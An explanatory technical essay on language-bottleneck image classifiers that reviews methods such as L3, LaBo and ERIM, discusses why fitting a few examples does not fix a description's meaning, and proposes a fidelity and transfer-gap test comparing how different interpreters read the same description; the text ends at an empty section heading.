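# Testing whether a description means the same thing to different interpreters

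## Classifiers that see a concept only through its description

A language-bottleneck classifier is an image classifier that stores what it learns as a short text in ordinary language. It takes a few labelled pictures and produces a *description*, such as "a red circle above a green square". An *interpreter* then labels new pictures only by comparing each one with the description. The interpreter is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, but it can also be a person. Researchers build these classifiers partly because language might help a system generalise from few examples, and partly because the result looks easy to inspect, since anyone can read the description.

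A separate test can show whether the sentence means the same thing to a human reader as it does to the interpreter. Another model or a person gets the same sentence and some new images, and we check whether they assign the same labels as the first interpreter. If so, the words probably convey the concept; otherwise, the first interpreter may be reading them in its own way. How these classifiers get their descriptions helps explain why agreement isn't guaranteed.

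### Learning from a few images

Most image classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, but in few-shot classification they get very few, often between one and ten per class. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning with Latent Language* that this is difficult because any family of models rich enough to capture the true rule is also likely to overfit, or learn accidental features of the examples.

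To learn a new class from only a few images, a model is usually trained on many other tasks first and then evaluated on new ones. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) describes the standard set-up. Each task has N classes with K labelled images per class, which together form the *support set*, and further images to sort into those classes. One common method, the prototype network, turns each support image into a vector, averages the vectors of each class into a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class whose prototype it most resembles. The learned concept is then a long list of numbers that a person can't read as a description. A language-bottleneck classifier replaces the prototype with a sentence.

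### How an interpreter produces a label

Two kinds of model commonly serve as interpreters. One kind scores how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$, which map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. In training, the model receives a batch of N true pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and the $N^2-N$ false pairings a low one. To classify an image $x$, one writes a text $w_k$ for each candidate class and computes

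$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(I(x), T(w_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(I(x), T(w_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The class with the highest probability wins. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns in training, controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, if one text has a cosine of 0.28 with the image and the only other text has 0.25, the first gets a probability of about 95%.

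This rule only compares texts, so with a single text the formula gives every image a probability of 1. A yes-or-no concept therefore needs either a second text to compare with the description or a cut-off on the cosine. Changing the second text can change the labels even if the description stays the same. Small changes of wording also matter. Radford and colleagues found that putting a class name into the frame "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3% over the bare name. A bare name can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the encoder can't determine from the word alone which one the user wants.

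The other kind of interpreter answers a question. A multimodal chat model receives the image, the description and a request such as "Does this image fit the description? Answer yes or no." The label is the model's answer or, for a finer measure, whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gives the higher probability. This method needs no rival text, but the wording of the question and the choice to let the model reason at length before answering are now part of the interpreter. A person who gets the same instruction is also an interpreter of this kind.

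### Learning with Latent Language, step by step

L3, a method by Andreas and colleagues, is the clearest example of a strict language bottleneck. It predates CLIP, so they had to train their own interpreter.

They began with 9,000 practice tasks, each consisting of images of one concept and a true description of it. On these they trained an interpretation model $f(x; w)$, which takes an image $x$ and a description $w$ and returns the probability that the image fits:

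$$f(x; w) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{enc}(w)^\top \mathrm{rep}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{rep}(x)$ is a vector for the image, computed by a pretrained vision network followed by two additional trained layers, $\mathrm{enc}(w)$ is a vector for the sentence, and $\sigma$ maps their product to a value between 0 and 1. The design resembles CLIP's, except that it computes each description's probability independently of other descriptions.

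On the same practice tasks they trained a second network, the proposal model $q$, to go in the other direction, from images to a description. It averages the vectors of the support images and generates a sentence from the average, much as a captioning system would. This supplies plausible candidates, which are needed because searching all English sentences is impossible.

When a new concept arrives, it comes with images and no description. The system draws ten sentences from $q$, computes for each one the loss that $f$ incurs on the support set, and keeps the sentence with the lowest:

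$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w \in \{w_1, \dots, w_{10}\}} \sum_j L\big(f(x_j; w), y_j\big)$$

If all the support images are positive examples, as they are in the image experiment, the loss reduces to $-\sum_j \log f(x_j; w)$, and the system picks the sentence $\hat{w}$ with the highest product of probabilities $f(x_j; w)$ across those images. To label a new image, it computes $f(x; \hat{w})$ without using the support images again. The bottleneck counts as strict because everything the system has learned about the concept has to be in $\hat{w}$.

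Andreas and colleagues tried this on ShapeWorld, a synthetic world of coloured shapes. The learner sees four images that share a spatial relation, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and must decide whether a fifth image also shows it, which it does half the time. Every scene contains two or three irrelevant shapes. A grammar generates the true descriptions from a vocabulary of only 30 words, with eight colours and eight shapes. Half of the test problems use concepts described in the practice tasks, and half use new ones.

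On the test set, L3 labelled 70% of the images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A meta-learning baseline similar to the prototype network, but without language, reached 64%. Accuracy rose to 78% when the interpreter $f$ received the true description instead of an inferred one. It still mislabelled 22% of the images, even though the language had only 30 words and $f$ had trained on it. Part of L3's error therefore comes from how well the interpreter handles language and images, and would remain even if the descriptions were perfect.

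The inferred descriptions themselves were mostly wrong. Andreas and colleagues remark that the model often predicts correctly "even though its inferred descriptions rarely match the ground truth". Their appendix prints six ShapeWorld examples, which they say they did not cherry-pick:

| True description | Inferred description | True label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse | a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle | true | true |
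| a shape is below a white ellipse | a white shape is to the left of a yellow ellipse | false | true |
| a magenta triangle is to the left of a magenta pentagon | a magenta triangle is to the left of a pentagon | true | true |
| a green pentagon is to the right of a yellow shape | a green shape is to the right of a red semicircle | false | false |
| a red circle is above a magenta semicircle | a green triangle is above a red circle | false | true |
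| a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross | a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse | true | true |

Four of the six predictions are correct. The inferred sentence in the last row is a fair paraphrase of the true one, and the one in the third row only leaves out a colour. The first and fourth rows are odd. A person who read "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" would look for a semicircle, but the true concept doesn't involve one.

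Andreas and colleagues offer two explanations for correct predictions from incorrect sentences. Sometimes the description language is ambiguous, so several sentences fit the same images. Sometimes part of the sentence is enough. If the concept involves a circle and the test image has none, the word "circle" is enough to label the image correctly, whatever the rest of the sentence says. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper illustrates each with an example and doesn't count how often it applies. I suspect that $f$ may also match the word "semicircle" to pictures that contain an ellipse. The sentence would then be correct under $f$'s interpretation but wrong in English. Accuracy figures can't separate these cases, because $f$ produced every label.

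A second experiment in the same work gives at least weak support to the same conclusion. The learner sees five strings of letters before and after an edit and must apply the edit to a sixth. With a single sentence from the proposal model, 66% of the answers on the validation set were exactly right. This rose to 80% with the best of 100 sentences, as scored by $f$, compared with 75% for descriptions written by human annotators. So the interpreter did better with sentences selected using its own scores than with sentences from people. Andreas and colleagues infer that the model generalised better than the annotators, who occasionally wrote things like "I have no idea", and that may fully explain the result. But the numbers would be the same if selection had favoured sentences that happened to suit $f$.

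### Systems that use language more loosely

Many classifiers produce or consume text without depending on it in this way, and it is easy to mistake them for language-bottleneck classifiers.

Mu and colleagues asked whether L3 gains anything from the bottleneck. Their alternative, language-shaped learning (LSL), is a prototype network with an extra duty during training: from each class prototype it must also predict the class's description. The training loss is the classification loss plus a weighted language loss,

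$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLS}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NL}}$$

and at test time the part that predicts language goes in the bin. On ShapeWorld, LSL scored 67.3% and L3 66.6%, a difference within the margin of error, against 60.6% for the network without language. On photographs of birds, with five species to tell apart and one support image for each, the gap was wide: 61.2% for LSL, 58.0% without language, and 54.0% for L3. Mu and colleagues conclude that L3's advantage on ShapeWorld probably comes from what language training does to the image features, and that the bottleneck itself can do harm.

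That is a good argument against using the bottleneck to improve accuracy, but it leaves open what the sentence does once the bottleneck is in place. In L3, the sentence determines the label, whether that helps or hurts accuracy. One could keep LSL's language component and have it generate sentences, but they would not affect any label, so testing how other interpreters read them would reveal nothing about the classifier.

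LIDE, from *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions* (Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka, 2022), falls in between. It generates a caption for each image, encodes the caption, and classifies from a weighted sum of the image and caption vectors. On the same kind of bird task, it scored 67.5% with its own captions and 73.1% with captions written by people. With captions drawn at random from the whole test set, it still scored 58.9%, where guessing gives 20%. The text clearly matters, but LIDE keeps most of its accuracy with the wrong text because it also uses the image directly. When Nishida and colleagues removed the image vector and left only the text, accuracy fell to 49.6%. LIDE's captions also describe single images, while L3's sentence is supposed to state the concept.

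LaBo is harder to place. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had the language model GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, split them into short phrases, and selected up to 50 phrases per class. CLIP scores an image against every phrase, and the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_c \tilde{W}_{y,c}\; I(x)\cdot T(c)$$

where $c$ runs over the phrases and $\tilde{W}$ is a table of learned weights. No image information bypasses the phrases, so in one sense the bottleneck is intact. But the phrases don't determine the label. A badger is whatever scores high on a particular weighted mixture of phrases, including those that GPT-3 wrote for other classes, and with 50 phrases for each of ImageNet's thousand classes the mixture has 50,000 ingredients. The size of the mixture contributes a good deal. Averaged over 11 datasets, with one labelled image per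 class, accuracy was 41.9% with one phrase per class and 63.0% with fifty. If someone gave a person LaBo's phrases for "badger" without the weights, the person would have only part of the classifier, and a disagreement between the two would be hard to interpret.

### The same idea with current models

L3 used ten candidate sentences and 30 words. Today's multimodal models can generate a rule in free-form English from the examples, and several recent systems use them this way.

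*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger et al., 2026) applies the idea to Bongard problems, a set of puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle shows six drawings that share some property and six that lack it or share a contrasting one, and the solver must put the difference into words. The system uses a vision-language model to generate twelve candidate rules. A verifier then tries to turn each rule into a small program that separates the examples. If no program gets at least 90% of the training images right, the verifier has the vision-language model label images by reasoning in words instead. A rule counted as correct only if two human raters agreed that it was. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the system solved 51 of 99 problems, while the average human solves about 47.

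The method follows L3 in proposing sentences, scoring them on the examples and keeping the best. The description restricts the classifier less than in L3, though, because the verifier can still see the example images when it writes its programs or reasons in words. Langenfeld and colleagues raise the resulting worry that a model may give "spirals versus non-spirals" as its rule but in practice rely on some other cue, which the stated rule can't rule out. This is one of their reasons for preferring programs.

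ERIM, a training method from October 2026, has the same gap between its formal description and its implementation. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. The model first states a rule $R$ from the support set, then answers for a new image using only $R$ and that image. In practice, a single prompt covers both steps, so the model can still see the support images when it answers and doesn't have to use $R$. The first stage of training encourages true rules to some extent, because another language model discards worked examples whose stated rule disagrees with the real one. But the reinforcement learning that follows rewards only the format and the final answer, so a false rule doesn't reduce the reward if the answer is correct. ERIM's model averaged 93.1% on a task called operator induction, against 74.8% for the similarly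 sized Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but this improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that its answers follow from its rules.

The bottleneck is stricter when a program replaces the sentence, as in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025). For each concept in its Bongard-style datasets, the system starts from six positive and six negative images. A vision-language model lists objects, properties and actions that seem relevant, and a search combines these into logical rules, ranks the rules by accuracy on the examples, and breaks ties by a prior probability. The winning program alone then classifies new images. In the paper's opening example, the concept is candles together with a birthday cake, but a vision-language model on its own proposes "contains candle or candles", which also fits one of the negative images. The program's logic is exact, but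 its individual words still need interpreting, because a vision-language model decides whether each image contains a "birthday cake".

Some descriptions are not chosen by comparing candidates' scores. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model describes ten images of a class one by one, and a language model merges the ten texts into a single class description. Neither step scores the result on labelled images, so the text isn't tailored to one interpreter's scores, but nobody has yet checked that it picks out the class.

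Models also can't yet reliably infer a rule from examples. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) has 102 tasks in which a model must work out rules or procedures from illustrated teaching material and apply them to new images. The best model tested, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, fully solved 26.5% of them. Many of the failures had only one coordinate or one step wrong.

### Whose meaning?

L3 shows the difficulty most plainly because the model $f$ judged the ten candidate sentences, read the winning one, and produced the labels used to compute accuracy. No one else had to understand the sentence. The same is true of concept classifiers that take their scores from CLIP. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) objects that when CLIP supplies the concept scores for another vision model, the explanation of that model depends on "CLIP's notion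 of similarity" and can inherit CLIP's biases.

There is some evidence that CLIP and people understand these descriptions differently. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a LaBo phrase and asked which of them the phrase described. Averaged over 11 datasets, the annotators picked 14.1% of the images. They picked 22.5% when the phrases were chosen at random, without the selection step that favours discriminative ones. This comparison is weak evidence, because blurry images in some datasets account for part of the low figures and the selection step improved agreement on ImageNet. Still, people rejected most of CLIP's matches even though the phrases are ordinary English.

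An inferred description is a string of English words chosen because one interpreter scored it highly on a few images. It may mean what English speakers would take it to mean, or it may have a meaning that only that interpreter gives it.

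## Why fitting the examples does not settle what a description means

A high score on the support set is weak evidence about what a description means. A few images usually fit many different concepts, so the description may state the wrong one. Two interpreters can also understand the same description differently and still agree on every image in the support set. These two problems are easy to confuse because both can give good labels on the examples and bad labels elsewhere. Having someone else read the description reveals only the difference in understanding.

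### Many concepts fit the same few images

Nelson Goodman gave the standard argument in 1955. Suppose people have examined many emeralds and found them all green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invents the word *grue*. An object is grue if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims contradict each other about the color of the first emerald examined after $t$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that one could define infinitely many words like this.

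Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic. We mention $t$ to define "grue", but speakers of a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before $t$, otherwise green) would need to mention $t$ to define "green". So the form of the definitions doesn't favour green over grue, and the emeralds don't either.

Photographs give a less exotic example. Suppose the five positive images in a support set show striped animals standing on grass, and the five negative ones show plain animals standing on sand. At least four concepts fit all ten images, and they disagree about new ones:

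| Concept | Striped animal on sand | Plain animal on grass |
|---|---|---|
| striped | yes | no |
| on grass | no | yes |
| striped and on grass | no | no |
| striped or on grass | yes | yes |

The number of concepts that fit the examples grows quickly with the number of features that happen to coincide. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations. The support set contains two of them, and the other two can take any labels, which gives $2^2=4$ concepts. With $k$ coinciding features there are $2^{2^k-2}$ concepts, which is 64 for three features and 16,384 for four.

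More photographs of striped animals on grass wouldn't help. Goodman raised a similar objection to Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct colours from similarities between experiences. If green occurs only with black, Carnap's method can't recover green as a separate colour. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, used photographs of faces to build sets of examples that each fitted three concepts. Each concept was a pair of attributes. The five positive faces in a set shared three attributes, and any two of these were enough to separate them from the five negative faces. An ordinary few-shot learner found exactly one of the three concepts each time and labelled 89.0% of the new images correctly according to that concept. A learner that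 sampled several classifiers found 1.94 of the three on average, with 87.8% accuracy. The ordinary learner's accuracy doesn't show that two other concepts also fitted the examples. A system that keeps only its best-scoring sentence likewise discards the alternatives.

An image alone does not determine which concept is wanted. *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (2020) uses tasks in which one photograph can be a positive example of "wearing eyeglasses" and a negative example of "smiling". Only the other images in the support set indicate which attribute counts. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) describes a simple way this can go wrong. If a watermark happens to separate the training images, a model can learn the watermark and ignore the object.

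### One description can have several readings

Now suppose that the system finds the right words, "a striped animal". Its interpreter might still give high scores to grassy scenes when it gets this text, perhaps because striped animals and grass often appeared together in its training data. Write $f$ for the source interpreter, against which the system selected the description $w$, and $g$ for a target interpreter, which played no part in finding it. The two can satisfy

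$$f(x;w)=g(x;w)\quad\text{for every image } x \text{ in the support set}$$

and still differ on other images. Goodman's argument applies here to the word "striped" itself, and Saul Kripke later developed a related argument about the meaning of words in general.

The difference from choosing the wrong concept matters for the test. In both rows below the intended concept is "striped", and the new image shows a striped animal on sand:

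| Description | Source interpreter's reading | Another reader's reading | Source label | Other reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an animal on grass" | on grass | on grass | no | no |
| "a striped animal" | on grass | striped | no | yes |

As with L3's "semicircle", accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, because the source interpreter gives the same labels in both, but a comparison with a second reader can. The two readers agree on "an animal on grass", and that description correctly reports a mistaken rule. They disagree on "a striped animal", and anyone who read that description to inspect the classifier would get a false idea of how it works.

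### Trying many descriptions produces accidental fits

A description can also fit the support set by luck, and luck becomes more likely as the system tries more candidates. Take ten images, five positive and five negative, and a description whose reading has nothing to do with the concept. The interpreter's labels are then effectively ten coin flips, and all ten are right with probability $(1/2)^{10}=1/1024$. If the system tries 1,000 such descriptions, and their readings are independent of one another, the expected number of perfect fits is $1000/1024\approx0.98$. The chance of at least one is

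$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.62$$

So a search of this size will probably find a description with a perfect score even if every candidate is irrelevant.

A description that fits the examples by accident under one interpreter would rarely fit them under a second. If the second interpreter's reading of the lucky description is independent of the source interpreter's, it has a 1/2 chance of getting each label right and a 1/1024 chance of getting all ten right, because nobody selected the description for doing well under that reading. The expected number of the 1,000 candidates that fit by accident under both interpreters is about 0.001. On new images, the two interpreters would agree about half the time, and the probability that they agree on 15 or more out of 20 is only about 2%.

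More labelled images would expose the accident too, since the source interpreter would get about half of them wrong. But labels are scarce in few-shot learning, and comparing two interpreters doesn't require any.

The expected number of accidental fits is $M/2^n$ for $M$ candidates and $n$ images, so each extra image halves it and each doubling of the candidates cancels one image:

| Support images | Unrelated candidates | Expected accidental fits | Chance of at least one |
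|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 98 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 61% |

The mix of positive and negative examples also matters. An interpreter that answers "yes" to 90% of all images, whatever they show, has a 35% chance of fitting ten positive examples, but only about a 0.0006% chance of fitting five positive and five negative ones. L3 used four positive examples and ten candidate sentences. If the answers for each sentence had been coin flips, there would have been a 48% chance that at least one sentence fit all four examples. L3's proposal model supplied candidates much better than chance, but four positive examples do little to rule out a reading that is too broad.

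The same reasoning covers descriptions that are poor without being irrelevant. If a reading mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of images, it fits $n$ independent ones with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Adding this up over $M$ candidates gives a standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits perfectly has an error rate of at most

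$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For 1,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 99% with ten images, which is useless, and 10% with a hundred.

### Fluent text reduces the role of luck

The term $\ln M$ in the bound is the same for every candidate. If a language model assigns each text $w$ a probability $P(w)$ before the search uses any examples, $\ln(1/P(w))$ can replace $\ln M$, which gives a likely text a tighter bound than an unlikely one. For example, if all texts of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, $\ln(1/P(w))$ is about 108, and the bound is above 100% even with a hundred images. If the text is fluent enough that the language model gives each token a probability of 1/20 on average, the term falls to about 30 and the bound to 33%.

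*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) applies this idea to CLIP prompts. It compares a bound that counts every possible prompt equally with one that uses a language model's probabilities, and concludes that the prompts that generalise are those that fit the training data and are likely as text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, object that these bounds are informative only when data is plentiful. They get useful bounds from less data by measuring how natural a prompt is for the task, and show that favouring natural prompts tightens the bounds because it limits the search. A search that ignores fluency, such as the gradient searches that turn up nonsense prompts, does not get these tighter bounds.

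*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a related result for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A prompt's performance on the examples carries over to new data if the examples greatly outnumber the prompt's tokens, and in general this requirement can't be loosened. A ten-word description chosen on ten images falls far short of it.

Even a good bound would not settle what a description means, because all these results hold the interpreter fixed and assume that new images come from the same source as the old ones. A fluent sentence that fits the examples is less likely to do so by chance under that interpreter, but another reader might still understand it differently.

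### Real candidates are not independent

The coin-flip calculation assumes that an unrelated reading gets each image right or wrong independently of the other images, and that different candidates have independent readings. The argument for a second interpreter also assumes that its errors are independent of the source interpreter's. Real systems break all of these assumptions.

Candidates are often paraphrases of each other, like "a striped animal" and "an animal with stripes", and these usually fit or fail together. If the 1,000 candidates consist of 100 groups of ten paraphrases, the expected number of accidental fits stays at 0.98, but the chance of at least one drops from 62% to 9%. When a group does fit by accident, all ten paraphrases fit, and their agreement looks like extra support for the description.

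Proposing candidate descriptions from the support images makes correct ones more likely, but it also favors descriptions of anything else the images share. The images may all share a feature by coincidence, such as grass. If all ten animal photographs were taken on grass, "on grass" is certain to fit them, and it would also fit a thousand photographs from the same place.

Two interpreters may also share their mistakes, especially if they learned from similar data. Suppose that, when using the lucky description, the second interpreter has a 90% chance of giving each image the same label as the first, instead of a 50% chance. It would then confirm all ten labels about 35% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for an independent interpreter. The calculation is a good reason to distrust a perfect score after a large search, but it doesn't give the error rate of any real system.

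### Held-out images from the same source are not enough

Machine learning researchers usually test on held-out images, which the system did not use for training or selection. This catches descriptions that fit the original examples only by chance. It does not rule out the description "on grass" if the held-out photographs also show striped animals on grass and plain animals on sand.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They distinguish this from cases in which a misleading feature predicts the training labels better than the right one, so any successful learner will use it. In an underspecified problem, a good predictor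 would score just as well as a bad one, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the procedure returns.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day could come from $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ days, or from $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$ days. Early data can't distinguish such pairs, yet two pairs that fit the same early data in their simulation predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

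Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet the copies were nearly equally accurate, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. Two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images from the classes the two datasets share, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For a larger model pretrained on much more data, disagreement was lower but still rose, from 9.4% on ImageNet to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

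Some of that rise is expected, because ResNet-50 got only 25.9% of ObjectNet right, and models that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of just 0.2 points, so classifiers with almost the same score gave different labels to half the images. Matching accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two classifiers have learned the same concept.

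*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately looks for such alternatives by training sets of models that do similarly well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It treats underspecification as a matter of degree, since all but the simplest tasks have some, and warns that even a high score on shifted data may be an accident. Likewise, an interpreter's reading of a description could happen to suit one unusual collection of images. Neither work gave the same sentence to different interpreters, but two interpreters with the same description are also two classifiers, and their agreement on familiar images doesn't guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones.

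### Language narrows the options if the interpreter reads it normally

Andreas and colleagues give a good reply to much of this in their argument for L3. People don't have words for most of the strange concepts that fit a support set, so a system that has to use ordinary language will rarely consider them. "Left of the circle" is easier to say than "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column", and much more likely to describe something useful. Language acts as a *prior*, a preference among hypotheses that exists before the examples arrive.

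Goodman's own answer to the grue problem is similar. People prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions, which makes it *entrenched*, while "grue" has no such history. Philosophers dispute whether this solves the problem (*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it doesn't), but it explains why a plain English description is more likely than a random rule to state a natural concept.

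The strength of this prior depends on the interpreter. L3's shape world has only 2,643 distinct descriptions. Suppose a typical one, read as English, is true of one scene in ten. Then the expected number that fit four unrelated scenes by accident is $2643\times0.1^4\approx0.26$, so four images narrow down the concept considerably. If the interpreter reads the same descriptions so loosely that it accepts each one for half of all scenes, the expected number is $2643\times0.5^4\approx165$. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but it shows how a small, sensible vocabulary can lose its value as a prior when the interpreter doesn't use the words as speakers do.

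Experiments on text show that models can differ in this way. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sets of sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. They tested the models on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed. On sentiment tasks, both versions usually labelled texts by sentiment. On tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the original version tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning.

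Si and colleagues also added an instruction in plain English that named the feature to use. When that was the less usual feature, such as length or punctuation, the instruction-trained version used it on 30.5% of the texts without the instruction and on 54.7% with it, averaged over tasks. The original version went from 46.9% to 44.5%. A model that used both features equally often would score 50%, so the instruction brought one version only slightly above that level and had almost no effect on the other. These models are several years old, and current ones probably follow such instructions much better. But how well a given interpreter follows them has to be tested separately, because its score on the support set can't measure that.

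## Setting up the test and scoring it

Testing a description on a target interpreter takes five steps:

1. Freeze the description, so that nobody changes a word of it from then on.
2. Write down everything else that the target interpreter will receive, such as class names, weights, a cut-off or the wording of the question.
3. Run the classifier on the *probe set*, a collection of new images, and record its label for each one.
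4. Have each target interpreter label the same images from the description, without seeing the support set or the classifier's labels.
5. Compare the two sets of labels image by image.

### What the target interpreter receives

Fixing the description before the test prevents the target interpreter from influencing the choice of wording. If researchers try ten wordings and keep the one that a second model interprets best, that model has influenced the choice, so they need a third model for the test. The probe images also have to be new. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) study short texts that describe what a single unit of a neural network responds to, and they warn against scoring such a text on the images used to produce it.

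In the strictest version of the test, the target gets the description, an image and a fixed question. The description should usually leave out class names, because a model given "a sparrow with a striped brown head" may recognise sparrows and ignore the rest. Yang and colleagues automatically deleted class names from LaBo's phrases, which would help here. Another model that scores images against text could also use LaBo's table of weights, but a person couldn't do much with thousands of weights. Researchers could instead test single phrases, but that would only show how others interpret the phrases, not whether they can reproduce the classifier.

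The question needs a fixed wording because instructions can change a model's score considerably. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) had vision-language models infer a concept from one positive image and a few negative ones. They scored *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on positive images and its accuracy on negative ones. GPT-6.1 Terra rose from 71.4% to 88.6% when the prompt added that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept, while Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, got slightly worse. The effect may be smaller for a model that reads a description instead of inferring the concept, but a 17-point gap between prompts is larger than many differences the test is supposed to detect. One remedy is to choose several wordings in advance and report the score for each. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*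 (2025) takes this approach with Llama 3.2 Vision, varying the prompt to check whether the model's judgements of image and text stay consistent.

Each image should also get its own query. Ogata and colleagues did this so that a model couldn't use one test image as a clue to another. People can't forget earlier images, and they also get tired. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) recommend shuffling the image order for each participant, since otherwise two people may make the same mistakes just because both were tired by the end.

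### Fidelity and the transfer gap

Call the classifier $h$, the description $w$ and the probe images $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The *fidelity* of an interpreter $g$ is the share of probe images on which it gives the classifier's label:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i;w)=h(x_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The *transfer gap* is the fidelity lost by moving from the source interpreter $f$ to the target $g$:

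$$\text{transfer gap}=\mathrm{Fid}(f)-\mathrm{Fid}(g)$$

A language-bottleneck classifier such as L3 consists only of the description and the source interpreter, so $h(x)=f(x;w)$. Source fidelity is therefore 100% by construction, and the transfer gap is the fraction of inputs on which the target interpreter's output differs from the source's.

Often, though, someone writes a description afterwards for a classifier that works in some other way. The texts that Oikarinen and colleagues study are of this kind, since the unit responds as it does whether or not anyone describes it. Source fidelity can then be well below 100%, and researchers have to measure it. Two invented results show why:

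| | Source fidelity | Target fidelity | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-bottleneck classifier | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Description written afterwards | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

The target reproduces 80% of the labels in both rows. In the top row, the whole loss comes from changing the interpreter. In the bottom row, the description was already an imperfect account of the classifier, and changing the interpreter lowered fidelity very little. A small gap alone doesn't show that the description is good, because two interpreters at 52% and 50% also have a gap of 2 points, so a test report should include both fidelities.

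### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity compares an interpreter's labels with the classifier's, and accuracy compares them with the true labels. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose again that the true concept is "striped" but the source interpreter reads "a striped animal" as "on grass". In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 25 show each combination of striped or plain animal and grass or sand. A person given the description labels all 100 correctly but agrees with the classifier on only 50, so their accuracy is 100% and their fidelity is 50%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the description had transferred perfectly.

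Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity either. If a classifier and a target have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on a yes-or-no task, they can agree on any share of images between $|p_1+p_2-1|$ and $1-|p_1-p_2|$. If both accuracies are 70%, which is what L3 achieved, agreement can range from 40% to 100%.

True labels are still worth collecting when they are easy to get. Fidelity doesn't depend on them, but researchers can use them to see which side made the mistake when the two disagree.

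### Correcting for chance

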